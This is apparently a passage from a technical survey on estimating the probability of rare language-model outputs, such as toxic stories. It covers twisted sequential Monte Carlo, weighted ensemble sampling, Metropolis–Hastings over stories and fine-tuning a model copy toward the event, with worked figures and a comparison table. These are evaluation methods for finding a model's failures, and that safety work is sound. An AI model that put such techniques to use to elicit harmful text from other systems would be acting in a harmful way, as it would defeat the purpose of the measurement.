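The randomness can also come from the model's own choice of words after a fixed prompt. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, multiply the model's distribution p0 over texts s by a potential φ, a function that is high for the texts of interest:

σ(s) = p0(s) · φ(s) / Z.

If φ is 1 when the rare event occurs and 0 otherwise, Z is the event's probability.

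The model writes from left to right, but φ applies only to the finished text. Diffusion attacks have the same problem with unfinished images. Zhao and colleagues train a "twist" function ψ to estimate the average of φ over all the ways a partial text could continue. They then write K texts in parallel and redraw them by weight after each new token, as Wu, Trippe and colleagues did with diffusion chains. The weight of a text is

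[p0(token) / q(token)] · [ψ(now) / ψ(one token earlier)],

where both token probabilities depend on the text so far and q is the distribution that supplied the token.

Suppose 90% of stories begin with word A and 10% with word B, and the event follows in 0.1% of the A stories and 20% of the B stories. Its overall probability is 2.09%. If we draw 1,000 beginnings from the model, about 900 are As and 100 are Bs. Resampling them with a perfect twist gives about 43 As and 957 Bs, the correct proportions among stories where the event occurs. If the twist wrongly gives A 0.01 and B 0.1, resampling gives about 474 As instead. The estimate of Z is still right on average, because the next weight divides by the same wrong twist, but it varies more from run to run.

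Zhao and colleagues also derive a way to check how far the samples' distribution is from σ. The logarithm of the estimated Z is too low on average. If one of the K texts is an exact draw from σ and the algorithm always keeps a copy of it, the average is too high instead. The gap between the two averages is an upper bound on the distance between the samples' distribution and σ. The check needs an exact draw, which may be hard to get when the event is very rare.

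The samples can also be used as training data. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes using twisted sampling to find a model's low-reward outputs and training the model to produce them less often.

### Tests on rarer events

Liu and colleagues tested twisted sampling on a small story-writing model. The event was a story that scored above a threshold on a toxicity classifier. They also tested LMTailRisk, an importance sampler that changes the model's internal signals. Their own method, weighted ensemble, draws every token from the original model. It pauses at intervals to group the partial stories, copies stories in sparse groups and removes some from crowded ones. It adjusts the stories' weights to keep each group's total probability unchanged.

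Each method generated 14,336 stories per run, and the results cover 40 runs. The last row is a calculation from the reference probability.

| Method | Average estimate, per million stories | Standard deviation of one run | Runs that return zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sampling | 13.7 | 43.1 | 12.5% |
| LMTailRisk | 16.7 | 37.2 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, least variable version | 12.9 | 20.0 | 2.9% |
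| Direct sampling | 12.4 | 29.4 | 84% |

Twisted sampling returned zero much less often than direct sampling would, but occasional large estimates gave it a higher standard deviation. The averages are too close to rank the methods. The reference value of 12.4 comes from only about 13 toxic stories among a million, so it is uncertain by more than a quarter.

The methods differed more clearly on another prompt, where Liu and colleagues widened the definition of the event after sampling. The reference probability rose to 289 per million, but the reused samples gave estimates of only 113 for twisted sampling and 121 for LMTailRisk, because these methods had aimed at one kind of failure and missed most of the newly included cases. Samples from four versions of weighted ensemble gave 285 to 330.

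In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply Metropolis–Hastings to whole stories. Each proposal cuts the story at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. The target distribution favours stories with extreme readability scores, more strongly at each stage. With about 400 million tokens for each method, the chains measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. Dorman and colleagues discarded the start of each chain and any stage where separate chains disagreed too much. Doubling the chains' length still changed some estimates for the rarest stories by almost their full size, so those estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

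The chains also found a failure nobody had specified. Some of the least readable stories repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned this text a high probability.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) report that Dorman and colleagues' method found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Their own method combines optimisation with sampling. It uses gradient steps to train a copy of the model until the event becomes common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, then samples texts from the copy and uses importance weights to correct for the change. When the event was the appearance of particular tokens, with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2,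 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability.

Optimisation can also make the copy concentrate on one way of producing the event and neglect others. The importance weights would correct for this if the sample included the neglected texts, but it may never include them. The observed weights can then look stable while the estimate is far too low.
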